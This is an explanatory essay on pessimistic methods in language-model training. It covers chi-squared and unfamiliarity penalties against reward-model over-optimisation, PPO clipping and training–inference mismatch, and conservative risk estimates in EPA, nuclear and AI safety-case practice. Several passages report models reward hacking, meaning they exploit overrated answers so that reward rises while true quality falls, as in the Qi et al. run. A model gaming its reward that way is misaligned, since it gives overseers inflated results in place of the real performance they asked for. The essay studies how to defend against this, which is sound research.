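$$\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\beta D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad D_{\chi^2}=\tfrac12(C^\pi-1),$$

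where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the base model. $C^\pi$ is the average squared importance weight $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over the base model's answers. The solution gives each answer the weight

$$w(y)=\max\Big\{0,\frac{\hat r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

with $\lambda$ chosen so that the weights average 1. Answers that score below $\lambda$ never appear, and above it the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

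The algorithm draws $N$ answers to estimate $\lambda$. It then goes through a second batch and accepts each answer with a probability proportional to its weight, scaled so that only an answer with the maximum possible score is certain to be accepted. It returns the first answer it accepts, or one more random draw if it accepts none.

In the mathematics example, $\beta=0.1$ gives $\lambda=0.60$. Ordinary wrong answers get a weight of zero, correct ones 1.99 and the overrated wrong answer 3.99. The method therefore returns a correct answer 99.6% of the time and the overrated one 0.4% of the time. It needs about four draws on average. Allowing 10,000 draws changes almost nothing because the method stops at the first answer it accepts, whereas best-of-N compares all 10,000 and picks the overrated one.

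The more common Kullback–Leibler penalty makes the weight exponential in the score, so it protects less against overrated answers when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=0.02$ it would return the overrated answer 98% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the $\chi^2$ penalty, although $\beta$ doesn't measure quite the same thing for the two penalties.

The penalty counts as pessimism because it comes from a lower bound. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the base model's own answers. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

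$$v(\pi)\ge\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\sqrt{C^\pi\varepsilon^2}\ge\mathbb E_\pi[\hat r]-\frac{\beta C^\pi}2-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

The right-hand side differs from the penalised objective only by a constant, so the same policy maximises both. The usual argument for choosing the policy with the highest lower bound then applies, and with the best $\beta$, the regret against any rival $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\varepsilon^2}$. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee much less.

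For best-of-N, ignoring constants and logarithms, the corresponding limit is

$$\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

As $N$ grows, the first term falls because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term rises without limit. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $C^{\pi^*}=4$, the best choice of $N$ is about 86 and gives about 0.14, while the pessimistic method gives 0.02. The pessimistic method's guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $N$ at a fixed $\beta$. Accuracy can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, but not below that level.

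Huang and colleagues tested both methods on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), and the mathematics and chemistry parts of a general knowledge test (MMLU). The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, with up to 8,192 answers per question. The columns are four reward models in order of size.

| Task and method | OASST | Gemma | Llama | ArmoRM |
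|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, pessimistic | 0.9 | 5.6 | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| GSM8K, best-of-N | −5.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 | 13.1 |
| MMLU, pessimistic | −0.7 | 14.3 | 24.5 | 21.1 |
| MMLU, best-of-N | −5.6 | 7.6 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| MATH, pessimistic | 3.4 | 18.4 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| MATH, best-of-N | 3.3 | 15.4 | 41.7 | 21.7 |

The pessimistic method did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, but many of the differences are within statistical error. The clearest gain is on GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model, where best-of-N made the answers noticeably worse. The comparison also favours pessimism, since it uses the best $\beta$ for each case but the same large $N$ for best-of-N in every case. When answers are either right or wrong, theory predicts that a well-chosen $N$ is already close to optimal. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the method prevents a collapse in performance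 than that it finds better answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A $\chi^2$ penalty treats all departures from the base model alike, including those towards better answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026), Yu, Wu and Block instead penalise individual answers that look unfamiliar to the reward model. They train a small second network to predict the activations in one layer of the frozen reward model, using the base model's answers to GSM8K training questions. The second network predicts well for answers like those and badly for unusual ones. They subtract its squared prediction error from the reward model's score before choosing the best of $N$ answers.

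The base model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the reward model was OASST. Each cell of the table shows the highest accuracy at any $N$, followed by the accuracy at $N=512$.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

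On GSM8K, the combination removed most of the decline, leaving a drop of 1.5 points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it compares the method's peak with the reward model's result at $N=512$. With both at $N=512$, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

Yu and colleagues also varied the weight on the penalty in a separate GSM8K test, from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only).

| Weight on the penalty | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at $N=512$ |
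|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

The best weight for the penalty is high, and dropping the reward model lowers the score by only about a point. On the two harder datasets, dropping it improved the results, even though the second network was trained only on GSM8K answers. Most of the benefit therefore comes from preferring typical answers, just as some of the simulated robots did well by staying within their data regardless of the reward. This works when the base model's typical answers are good. In one of the paper's examples, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the gain may therefore come from selecting answers in the requested format.

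The method's performance depends on how it measures familiarity. Predicting the outputs of a random network, a standard technique in reinforcement learning, gave at most 74.9% at $N=512$. A larger second network that predicted the activations more accurately also did worse, because it predicted them well even for unusual answers. The penalised score isn't a lower confidence bound, because a prediction error of 2 doesn't mean that the reward could be wrong by 2. Yu and colleagues' proof that the method beats best-of-N covers only a simplified linear setting.

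In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) give broader evidence that unfamiliarity is a useful warning sign. They train the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, then use the remaining information to measure how far each answer is from typical ones. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were outliers by this measure. They penalise this distance during reinforcement learning.

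### Pessimism without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. DPO also over-optimises, as Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) found in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. The trained model's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped.

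The PEPO method first appeared in February 2026. It splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains one model on each. For each possible answer, it takes the lowest probability from any of the models, after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An answer therefore stays unlikely if any one model gives it a very low probability. To sample exactly from the resulting distribution, PEPO draws answers from one model and rejects those to which another model gives a much lower probability. The main experiments used a faster approximation that works one word fragment at a time.

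On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow general instructions, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with the starting model for Llama-3-8B and 87.2% for Mistral-7B. A training method with a $\chi^2$ penalty won 70.7% and 82.8%. PEPO's win rate also held steady with further training when the ensemble had enough models.

The theorem covers a finite table of prompts and answers. It bounds the regret using only how well the data cover the rival policy. Unlike earlier guarantees for such methods, it doesn't require knowing which model wrote the answers. But the bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is enormous for ordinary text. Even with one prompt and 100 possible answers, the theorem requires 43 models at 95% confidence. In the experiments, the method worked with two or three, and adding more sometimes made the results worse because each model had less data.

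### Guarantees that survive a shared error

According to Coste and colleagues, the minimum is safe as long as at least one ensemble member does not overestimate the answer's reward. Retraining with new seeds does little to ensure this if the overestimate comes from shared data or pretraining. PEPO trains its models on separate parts of the data, which makes their sampling errors independent, so its proof covers bad luck in the sample of comparisons. The proof also assumes that people's choices follow the true reward. If people prefer confident answers even when they are wrong, every part of the data contains the same bias, and the "true reward" in the theorem includes confidence.

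Confidence bounds on individual scores have a similar limit. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) choose the answer with the highest lower bound and allow for some judges being less reliable than others. They assume that the true reward is a linear function of known features. If those features leave out something important, collecting more comparisons narrows the interval around a wrong score.

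The guarantee from Huang and colleagues still holds when other models share the reward model's errors, because $\varepsilon^2$ includes all of the reward model's error. It also bounds the loss from errors too rare to find by testing. If one answer in a million is scored too high by 1, that adds only $10^{-6}$ to $\varepsilon^2$. With $C^\pi=4$, the resulting loss is at most 0.002, while best-of-N with a million draws has a 63% chance of including such an answer.

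The $\chi^2$ penalty also limits familiar-looking flaws. Lists made up about 8% of answers in the preference data that Eisenstein and colleagues used, so a penalty on unfamiliar answers might not apply to one more list. If the base model used lists equally often, raising their share to 50% would require $C^\pi$ to be at least 3.4, and the $\chi^2$ penalty discourages that increase however normal each list looks.

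To turn this into a safety claim, someone has to measure $\varepsilon^2$ against the true rewards, on a random sample of the base model's answers to the kind of prompts it will face. This requires checking many answers. Suppose people check 1,000 and find every score exactly right. At 95% confidence, up to 0.3% of scores could still be wrong, which allows $\varepsilon^2=0.003$ and, with $C^\pi=4$, a loss of 0.11. The best-of-N no-harm rule avoids this calculation by testing each $N$ on recorded outcomes, but it also needs correctly judged outcomes. For mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer. If the only available judgments come from the people who trained the reward model, the measured $\varepsilon^2$ will also miss any error they all make.

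## Experiments with clipped probability ratios in language-model training

Pessimistic reward estimates change which answers a language model learns to prefer. Trainers also limit how much the model changes in each training step, usually by clipping a ratio of probabilities. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) called their clipped objective pessimistic in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Clipping importance weights has been proved to bias value estimates downward when rewards are never negative, but here the ratio multiplies a number that can be positive or negative.

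### Where the ratios come from

In a typical setup, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model or an answer-checking program scores them. Each token (a word fragment) gets an advantage, usually its answer's score minus the average score of the answers to that prompt. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

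The model that learns from an answer is rarely quite the model that wrote it. Generating text is slow, so trainers often take several learning steps on one batch, and the model changes after the first. They also use one program to generate text and another to train, and the two round numbers differently. In one 4-bit number format, Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The importance ratio for a token is therefore a product of two ratios:

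$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu}=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability the generating program gave the token, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the training program computes from the same parameters, and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the probability after further training. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones, so the second ratio can be very large in these models.

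### What is pessimistic about the clipped objective

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) deals with the first ratio, $\rho=\pi_{\text{new}}/\pi_{\text{old}}$. For a token with advantage $A$, it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

averaged over the batch, where clip moves any ratio outside the range to its nearest end. The table uses $\epsilon=0.2$.

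| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Clipping alone would overestimate $\rho A$ in the second and third rows. Taking the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms prevents this, so the objective never exceeds the average of $\rho A$, called the surrogate. When the clipped term is smaller, moving the ratio further does not increase the objective, and the token contributes nothing to the gradient.

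This limit greatly improved performance in the original experiments on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The best version with a Kullback–Leibler penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with no limit averaged −0.39.

But the surrogate only approximates the real improvement. Suppose an answer has two tokens, each X or Y. XY and YX earn 1, YY earns 0.05 and XX earns nothing. The old model picks each token at random and earns 0.5125 on average. A new model picks Y 60% of the time, so its ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and clipping changes nothing. The surrogate predicts a gain of 0.005, but the new model earns 0.498 on average, a loss of about 0.015. The surrogate adds up the effects of changing each token separately and misses the effect of changing both together.

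*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the improvement from an update, equal to a surrogate minus a penalty. For answers of $T$ tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty is $2T(T-1)D^2$, where $D$ is the largest share of probability that the update moves at any one token. With 1,000 tokens and $D=0.001$, the penalty is about 2, twice the largest possible improvement. Most people run PPO without such a penalty, and *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the objective is then not generally a lower bound.

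### Capping a ratio has no safe direction

Truncated importance sampling is a common way to handle the ratio between the two programs. It replaces a ratio $k$ with $\min(k,C)$ and multiplies the result by the advantage, without then taking the smaller of the truncated and untruncated products.

Suppose the ratio is 10 and the cap is 2. A token with an advantage of +0.5 then contributes 1 instead of 5, which is too low, and a token with an advantage of −0.5 contributes −1 instead of −5, which is too high. Because the cap moves both contributions towards zero, we can't call the result a pessimistic estimate without knowing the mix of advantages. The training program also uses these numbers to weight changes to the model's parameters, and a parameter change can't be described as too low or too high in this sense.

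The cap does limit variance. If the generating program picks the token 1% of the time, an uncapped ratio of 10 adds $0.01\times10^2=1$ to the average squared ratio, while a ratio capped at 2 adds 0.04. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance in a trained mixture-of-experts model.

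### Too much caution about rare tokens

In February 2026, Qi and colleagues argued that PPO's clipping is too strict for rare tokens and too lax for common ones. If training raises a token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although the probability rose by less than 0.001. If training lowers another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, which is just inside the usual range, so PPO doesn't clip it, although the change is about 190 times as large.

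To test whether this slows learning, they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with GRPO, a version of PPO that compares answers to the same prompt. The model learned substantially faster when they removed the clipping limits for tokens to which the generating program gave a probability below 0.1. Removing only the upper limit helped little. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but the model's answers then lost their variety and its reward fell.

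The researchers also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. Many were numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since". The researchers interpret this as a sign that clipping blocks useful reasoning steps. This is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the lists are based on raw frequencies and also include "the" and commas.

Removing every limit doesn't work either. In another test, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. With importance weighting and no limit on the updates, accuracy eventually fell sharply and didn't recover. Truncating the ratios at 3 made this collapse come sooner. They suspect that this is because rare tokens have the most extreme ratios, so truncation most weakens what the model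 learns from those tokens.

A much narrower restriction was enough to stabilise training. It blocked an update only if the token came from a below-average answer and its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which was true of at most 0.5% of updates. The paper's own method, which limits the change in probability instead of the ratio, was more stable than ratio clipping in five larger experiments and reached better scores. Most of the updates that PPO's clipping blocked therefore seem to have been harmless or useful, while the few dangerous ones needed a different test.

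### When truncation only delays the collapse

In *Beyond Precision* (February 2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues reported more mixed results for truncation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 mathematics problems, and without any correction, accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps. They tried both truncating and discarding large ratios, for single tokens and for whole answers. Truncating single-token ratios at 2 prevented the collapse. Most of the other corrections only delayed it, and the model then failed more completely than it had with no correction.

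Cutting the learning rate to a tenth also kept the two programs' probabilities close together, which suggests that the mismatch depends on how training changes the model and isn't just constant rounding noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore lowered the learning rate in stages, timed by a sudden rise in answer length. This stabilised training with or without truncation.

Marek and Ryabinin offered an explanation in September. Suppose every answer earns the same reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero if the two programs agree, but otherwise it pulls the trained model towards the generating program's version, an effect Marek and Ryabinin call drift. The generating program then receives the updated parameters and rounds them in the same way, and the next batch pulls the model further.

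Importance ratios cancel the drift only if they are not truncated. Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 10%, the generating program gives it 2%, and there is only one alternative token. Both tokens have an advantage of +1. In units of the gradient for the token's log-odds, the drift without correction is $0.02-0.10=-0.08$. Exact ratios, which are 5 for this token, bring the drift to zero. Capping the ratio at 2 leaves a drift of −0.054, about two-thirds of the uncorrected value, so training makes the token rarer even though both tokens have the same advantage. If both advantages were −1, the cap would make the token more common.

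Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift with score centering, which subtracts the average update that the generating program's probabilities would produce at each point in the text. They tested it on Qwen3-0.6B with an arithmetic puzzle, adding fixed noise to the generating program's parameters. Centering stayed stable at every noise level. Truncation was stable with the least noise, but collapsed at about step 180 with more noise and at about step 40 with the most. In a 30-billion-parameter model with very coarse rounding, centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncation 12%, and every other method less than 5%. They deliberately chose these severe conditions, and with milder rounding centering and truncation were almost equal, at 52% and 51%.

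In October, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) confirmed in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that truncation on rare tokens brings part of the drift back, and measured the size of this effect for each source of mismatch. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on the same kind of puzzle for 40 steps, three times per method. The generating program used coarse rounding in one condition and kept the parameters from the start of training in the other. The model's test accuracy began at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when there was almost no mismatch.

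| Method | Coarse rounding | Old parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Truncation at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Truncation and centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Under coarse rounding, the drift that truncation brought back lowered scores by at most a few points. With old parameters, truncation did better than centering, but the two together did best. PPO failed with old parameters because the clipped ratio in these runs compared each new model only with the model just before the batch, which left out all the earlier changes. By November, *s³* (2026), a project that trains groups of cooperating models, was combining both kinds of correction. It discards tokens with extreme ratios and then adds centering to remove the drift this causes.

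### Moving the cap

Yu and colleagues kept truncation but changed where it acts. If the two programs' odds for a token differ by a factor of 3, the ratio is about 3 for a token with a probability of 1% and only 1.2 for one with a probability of 90%. A fixed cap of 2 therefore cuts the first and ignores the second, although the programs disagree equally about both. Their calibrated cap is

$$1+\lambda(1-p),$$

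where $p$ is the training program's probability for the token and $\lambda$ is 2.3. It allows a ratio of up to 3.3 at a probability of 1% but only 1.23 at 90%.

They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school mathematics, three times per method, and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | No correction | Fixed cap | Best other method | Calibrated cap |
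|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 31.0% | 31.4% | 34.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 35.8% | 36.0% | 36.7% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 68.3% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 69.9% |

The calibrated cap had the best average each time, but its lead over the next method was about as large as the variation between training runs. A test on the first model gives clearer evidence that the placement of the cap matters. A fixed cap of 1.13 truncated about the same share of tokens as the calibrated one, roughly 4%, but the model's average score fell from 28.9% before training to 8.9%.

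### Why a stable run is not a safety bound

Training can fail without changing the measurements people use to check it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with clipping and centering but never refreshed the generating program's parameters. Two of the three runs ended below the model's original accuracy of 33.4% and produced answers of only about 26 tokens. At points in answers that the original model had written, the probabilities from these two runs were still as close to those of a normally trained model as two normal runs are to each other. The damage was in text that the original model would rarely have produced. Refreshing the generating program's parameters once per run, when the importance ratios became too spread out, prevented these collapses.

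A run can also stay stable while the model learns the wrong thing. Qi and colleagues used their method to train a 4-billion-parameter model against a reward model. The reward rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later versions did worse on AlpacaEval 2, the test of general instructions. They attribute this decline to reward hacking. Their method limits how much each update changes the model, but many small changes can still produce a bad model.

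None of these training methods gives a lower confidence bound on the finished model's value. Getting one requires new answers from the finished model and a reliable way to judge them, even if training went smoothly.

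## The record of upper-bound risk estimates in regulation and safety cases

US regulators used deliberately high risk estimates decades before anyone trained a pessimistic critic. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed a suspected carcinogen in the 1980s, its staff calculated a "plausible upper bound", a figure that the true risk almost certainly did not exceed. The agency's political leaders rarely saw a range or a most likely figure. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986) argued that these bounds exaggerated some risks far more than the leaders knew, and that using them might leave the public less safe.

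### How cautious assumptions multiply

A cancer risk assessment multiplies three quantities: how much of a substance escapes, how much of it people take in, and how many cancers each unit of exposure causes. EPA staff made assumptions at every stage that raised the estimate. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For the "maximum individual risk", they assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the most polluted spot. Nobody can measure a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 directly, so the staff usually extrapolated from animals that had received very large doses. They used the most sensitive strain, counted benign tumours along with malignant ones, and converted doses by body surface area instead of weight, which made estimates from mice about 13 times higher.

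If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and the staff set each at twice its expected value, the result is $2^5=32$ times the expected risk, even though each of these choices looks prudent by itself. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, decision analysts considered only two values for each of three factors, and their lowest and highest estimates differed by a factor of 35,000. Standard procedure would have used the highest. The range reflects how little anyone knew about the solvent. It doesn't show how far the standard procedure overestimated the risk, because nobody knew the true risk.

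Bounding each factor separately also gives more confidence than intended. Suppose the five factors are independent and lognormal (the logarithm of each follows a bell curve) with the same spread, and an analyst sets each at its own 95% upper bound. The product then has about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being too low, rather than the intended 1 in 20. To get 95% confidence in the risk itself, the analyst has to work out the distribution of the product and take its 95% upper bound.

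### Larger risks can look smaller

Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint is that upper-bound estimates exaggerate some risks more than others. If every estimate were too high by the same factor, regulators could still rank the risks correctly. But if substance A is truly twice as dangerous as B, and the assessment doubles A's risk and multiplies B's by ten, B looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If they are rival pesticides, a ban on B moves farmers to A and causes more cancers. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but comparing them can still give the wrong ranking, just as subtracting one lower bound from another may not give a lower bound on the difference.

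Testing a substance more thoroughly can cause this problem by itself, because the most sensitive of many species will usually give a higher risk estimate than the most sensitive of a few. This is another instance of the optimizer's curse, and it tends to make the better-studied of two equally dangerous substances look worse.

The dispute over the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol involved two risks that the agency had estimated with unequal caution. The EPA expected the cut to leave 150,000 fewer children with potentially hazardous lead levels, and possibly to prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. It counted only harms that researchers had documented at or near existing exposures, and its estimate for adults left out women. Critics objected that less lead would mean more benzene, a carcinogen, but the EPA had extrapolated benzene's risk from workers whose exposure was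 more than 1,000 times the public's.

The cautious benzene figure didn't stop the rule. Even that figure came to fewer than four cancers a year from service stations, and further analysis suggested that benzene emissions would probably fall. So in the best-documented example in *The Perils of Prudence*, the distortion didn't change the decision. As evidence of actual misallocation, Nichols and Zeckhauser cite John Morrall's review, which found that cancer rules cost much more per life saved than safety rules. That fits their argument, but the public may also want to spend more on preventing cancer whatever the estimates are. Nichols and Zeckhauser call it an open question whether cautious assessments increase or decrease risk overall.

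Their remedy is to give each plausible estimate a probability and use the average. Suppose chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 each year, while chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of causing cancer in 1 in 1,000. A looks safer if regulators compare upper bounds, but B's average risk is 1 in 20,000, half of A's. If people dread dying of cancer more than dying in other ways, regulators can give cancer more weight in the decision without inflating its probability.

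### Finkel's reply

Adam Finkel, a fellow at the research institute Resources for the Future, answered this criticism in an article adapted from a 1989 paper. He disputed that the estimates were systematically too high, though he accepted that uneven caution distorts priorities and did not object to dropping worst-case exposure assumptions that good data could refute.

Some standard assumptions were not conservative. Assessments commonly ignored indirect exposure, such as breathing in chemicals that evaporate from a hot shower. Studies had found that models of how pollutants spread often gave predictions that were too low, especially over complicated terrain. Researchers at Harvard had found that the assumption critics complained about most, that risk is proportional to dose, was not unduly cautious on average, although it can give estimates thousands of times higher than rival models. They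 also found that for many chemicals the best-fitting curve was steeper at low doses than at high ones.

Assessors also treated people as if they were all equally susceptible, like inbred laboratory rodents. If a tenth of the population is 20 times as susceptible as everyone else, the average risk is 2.9 times what an assessor would calculate from the majority. Using the most sensitive animal strain may partly offset this, which is the official reason for doing it. Nichols and Zeckhauser object that some people are also less sensitive than average. Neither side had figures on how much human susceptibility varies, and such figures could support either position.

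Finkel also defended using upper confidence limits on animal data. If 5 rats in 50 develop tumours, the best guess is a 10% risk at that dose, but because of ordinary sampling error the true risk could be higher. He says "several times" higher, which is too strong for this example, since the exact 95% upper limit is about 20%, though that is still double the best guess.

He argues that, in compounding, the size of the errors matters as well as how often they occur. Radon levels in 5,000 Pennsylvania homes averaged about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about a fifth of the homes were above that level, because a few very high values pulled the average up. The five lognormal factors show the same effect. The 1 in the table is the median of their product.

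| Each factor's 95% bound | Average of the product | True 95% bound on the product | Product of the five separate bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times its median | 3 | 12 | 243 |
| 10 times its median | 134 | 172 | 100,000 |

The last column supports Nichols and Zeckhauser, because multiplying the separate bounds overshoots by a wide margin in both rows. The second row also supports Finkel. When uncertainty is large, the expected value is close to the 95% bound, so a regulator who switched to it from a properly calculated bound would hardly change the estimate. Switching to the median would understate the expected harm by a factor of 134.

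A best estimate also contains a judgement about which errors are worse. Suppose each unit of underestimation is $k$ times as bad as a unit of overestimation. Raising the estimate is then worthwhile as long as $k$ times the chance that it is too low exceeds the chance that it is too high, so the best estimate has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of being too low. This is the median if the two errors are equally bad, and the 95% upper bound if underestimation is 19 times as bad. Finkel argues that cautious estimates simply give more weight to avoiding large underestimates. This is a good defence of a bound compared with a fixed limit, but it doesn't help with chemicals A and B, where the loss is measured in cancers and the average already accounts for B's bad case.

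His strongest example against the critics is methylene chloride, a solvent once used to decaffeinate coffee. The EPA had cut its risk estimate for the solvent by a factor of nine. An analysis by government scientists suggested that a true 95% bound would have been 1.5 times higher than the original estimate. If so, the original estimate fell short of the confidence people assumed it had, despite its cautious steps.

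The two sides agree that assessors should report the possible values of a risk with their probabilities. Nichols and Zeckhauser would then normally use the average, while Finkel would let regulators choose the degree of caution openly in each case. He adds that rankings based on best estimates are often wrong too.

### Best estimates with stated uncertainty in nuclear regulation

If a large pipe breaks and a nuclear reactor loses its cooling water, emergency pumps have to flood the core before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. A 1974 US federal rule required plant owners to show by calculation that the cladding would stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Appendix K to the regulations prescribed cautious assumptions. Owners had to add 20% to the standard figure for the heat that fuel gives off after shutdown, start from 102% of licensed power to allow for measurement error, and ignore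 emergency water injected early in the accident.

In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) amended the rule to allow a realistic calculation, provided the owner estimated its uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The Commission said research since 1974 had shown that the prescribed method was much more pessimistic than current knowledge justified. Its unrealistic results could lead to poorer emergency systems and operating procedures, and were restricting some plants and raising the cost of electricity. Regulatory Guide 1.157, issued in 1989, accepts 95% as a high enough probability.

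A common way to meet this standard is to run the accident simulation 59 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time, and report the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 temperatures fall below the 95th percentile is $0.95^{59}\approx4.9\%$, so the highest temperature is at or above that percentile with just over 95% confidence. Bounding only the final temperature, rather than each input, avoids the compounding.

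The temperature limit didn't change, and owners could keep using Appendix K. But owners who used realistic calculations could now see how much margin they had and use some of it to run at higher power. In 2000 the NRC made a similar change to the 2% allowance for measurement error, so a plant with more accurate instruments could claim a smaller allowance and raise its output by the difference.

The old margins had also given some protection against effects that nobody had modelled. In Information Notice 2011-21, the NRC warned owners about a realistic accident model that did not properly account for fuel pellets conducting heat less well as they age. Real pellets could therefore be hotter at the start of an accident than in the model. Running the simulation more times would not have exposed the error, because every run contained it.

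Prescribed worst cases could also draw attention away from smaller accidents. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident criticised regulators and the industry for concentrating on large breaks, assuming that a plant able to survive those could handle anything smaller. The accident involved a much smaller leak, in which coolant escaped through a valve that had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening.

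### Conservative assumptions in AI safety cases

AI developers have no equivalent of Appendix K. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software set out how much assurance a given level of risk requires, but no such standard existed for the most capable AI systems in early 2025, according to Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. Developers therefore have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

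A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. Barrett and colleagues examine one whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. A supporting claim is that the system would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. Assuming no safeguards is conservative, since the developer may well have some, and it means nobody has to prove that they work. This is an "inability" argument because it depends on what the system can't do.

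Such arguments get harder to make as systems improve. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, and METR could not establish the bound, so the cautious part of the method failed. METR instead judged from the trend in earlier models, and some information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week research projects, which is a reasonable forecast but not an upper bound.

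A cautious conclusion can also rest on a faulty argument. Barrett and colleagues therefore separate the probability stated in a claim from confidence in the argument for it. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.1%, reviewers are 95% confident in the argument, and the chance would be 10% if the argument were wrong. The overall chance could then be about 0.6%, six times the stated limit. A developer can increase confidence in the argument by making a weaker claim, for example that the probability of large losses is below some limit instead of that there is no risk.

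They then worked out how confident reviewers must be in each part of an argument. For a small fragment whose seven components all had to hold, 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying the confidences gives $0.993^7\approx0.95$. Adding the doubts gives almost the same answer, a total doubt of 7 × 0.7% = 4.9%, and doesn't require the components to be independent. At 95% confidence in each component, the product would be only 70%.

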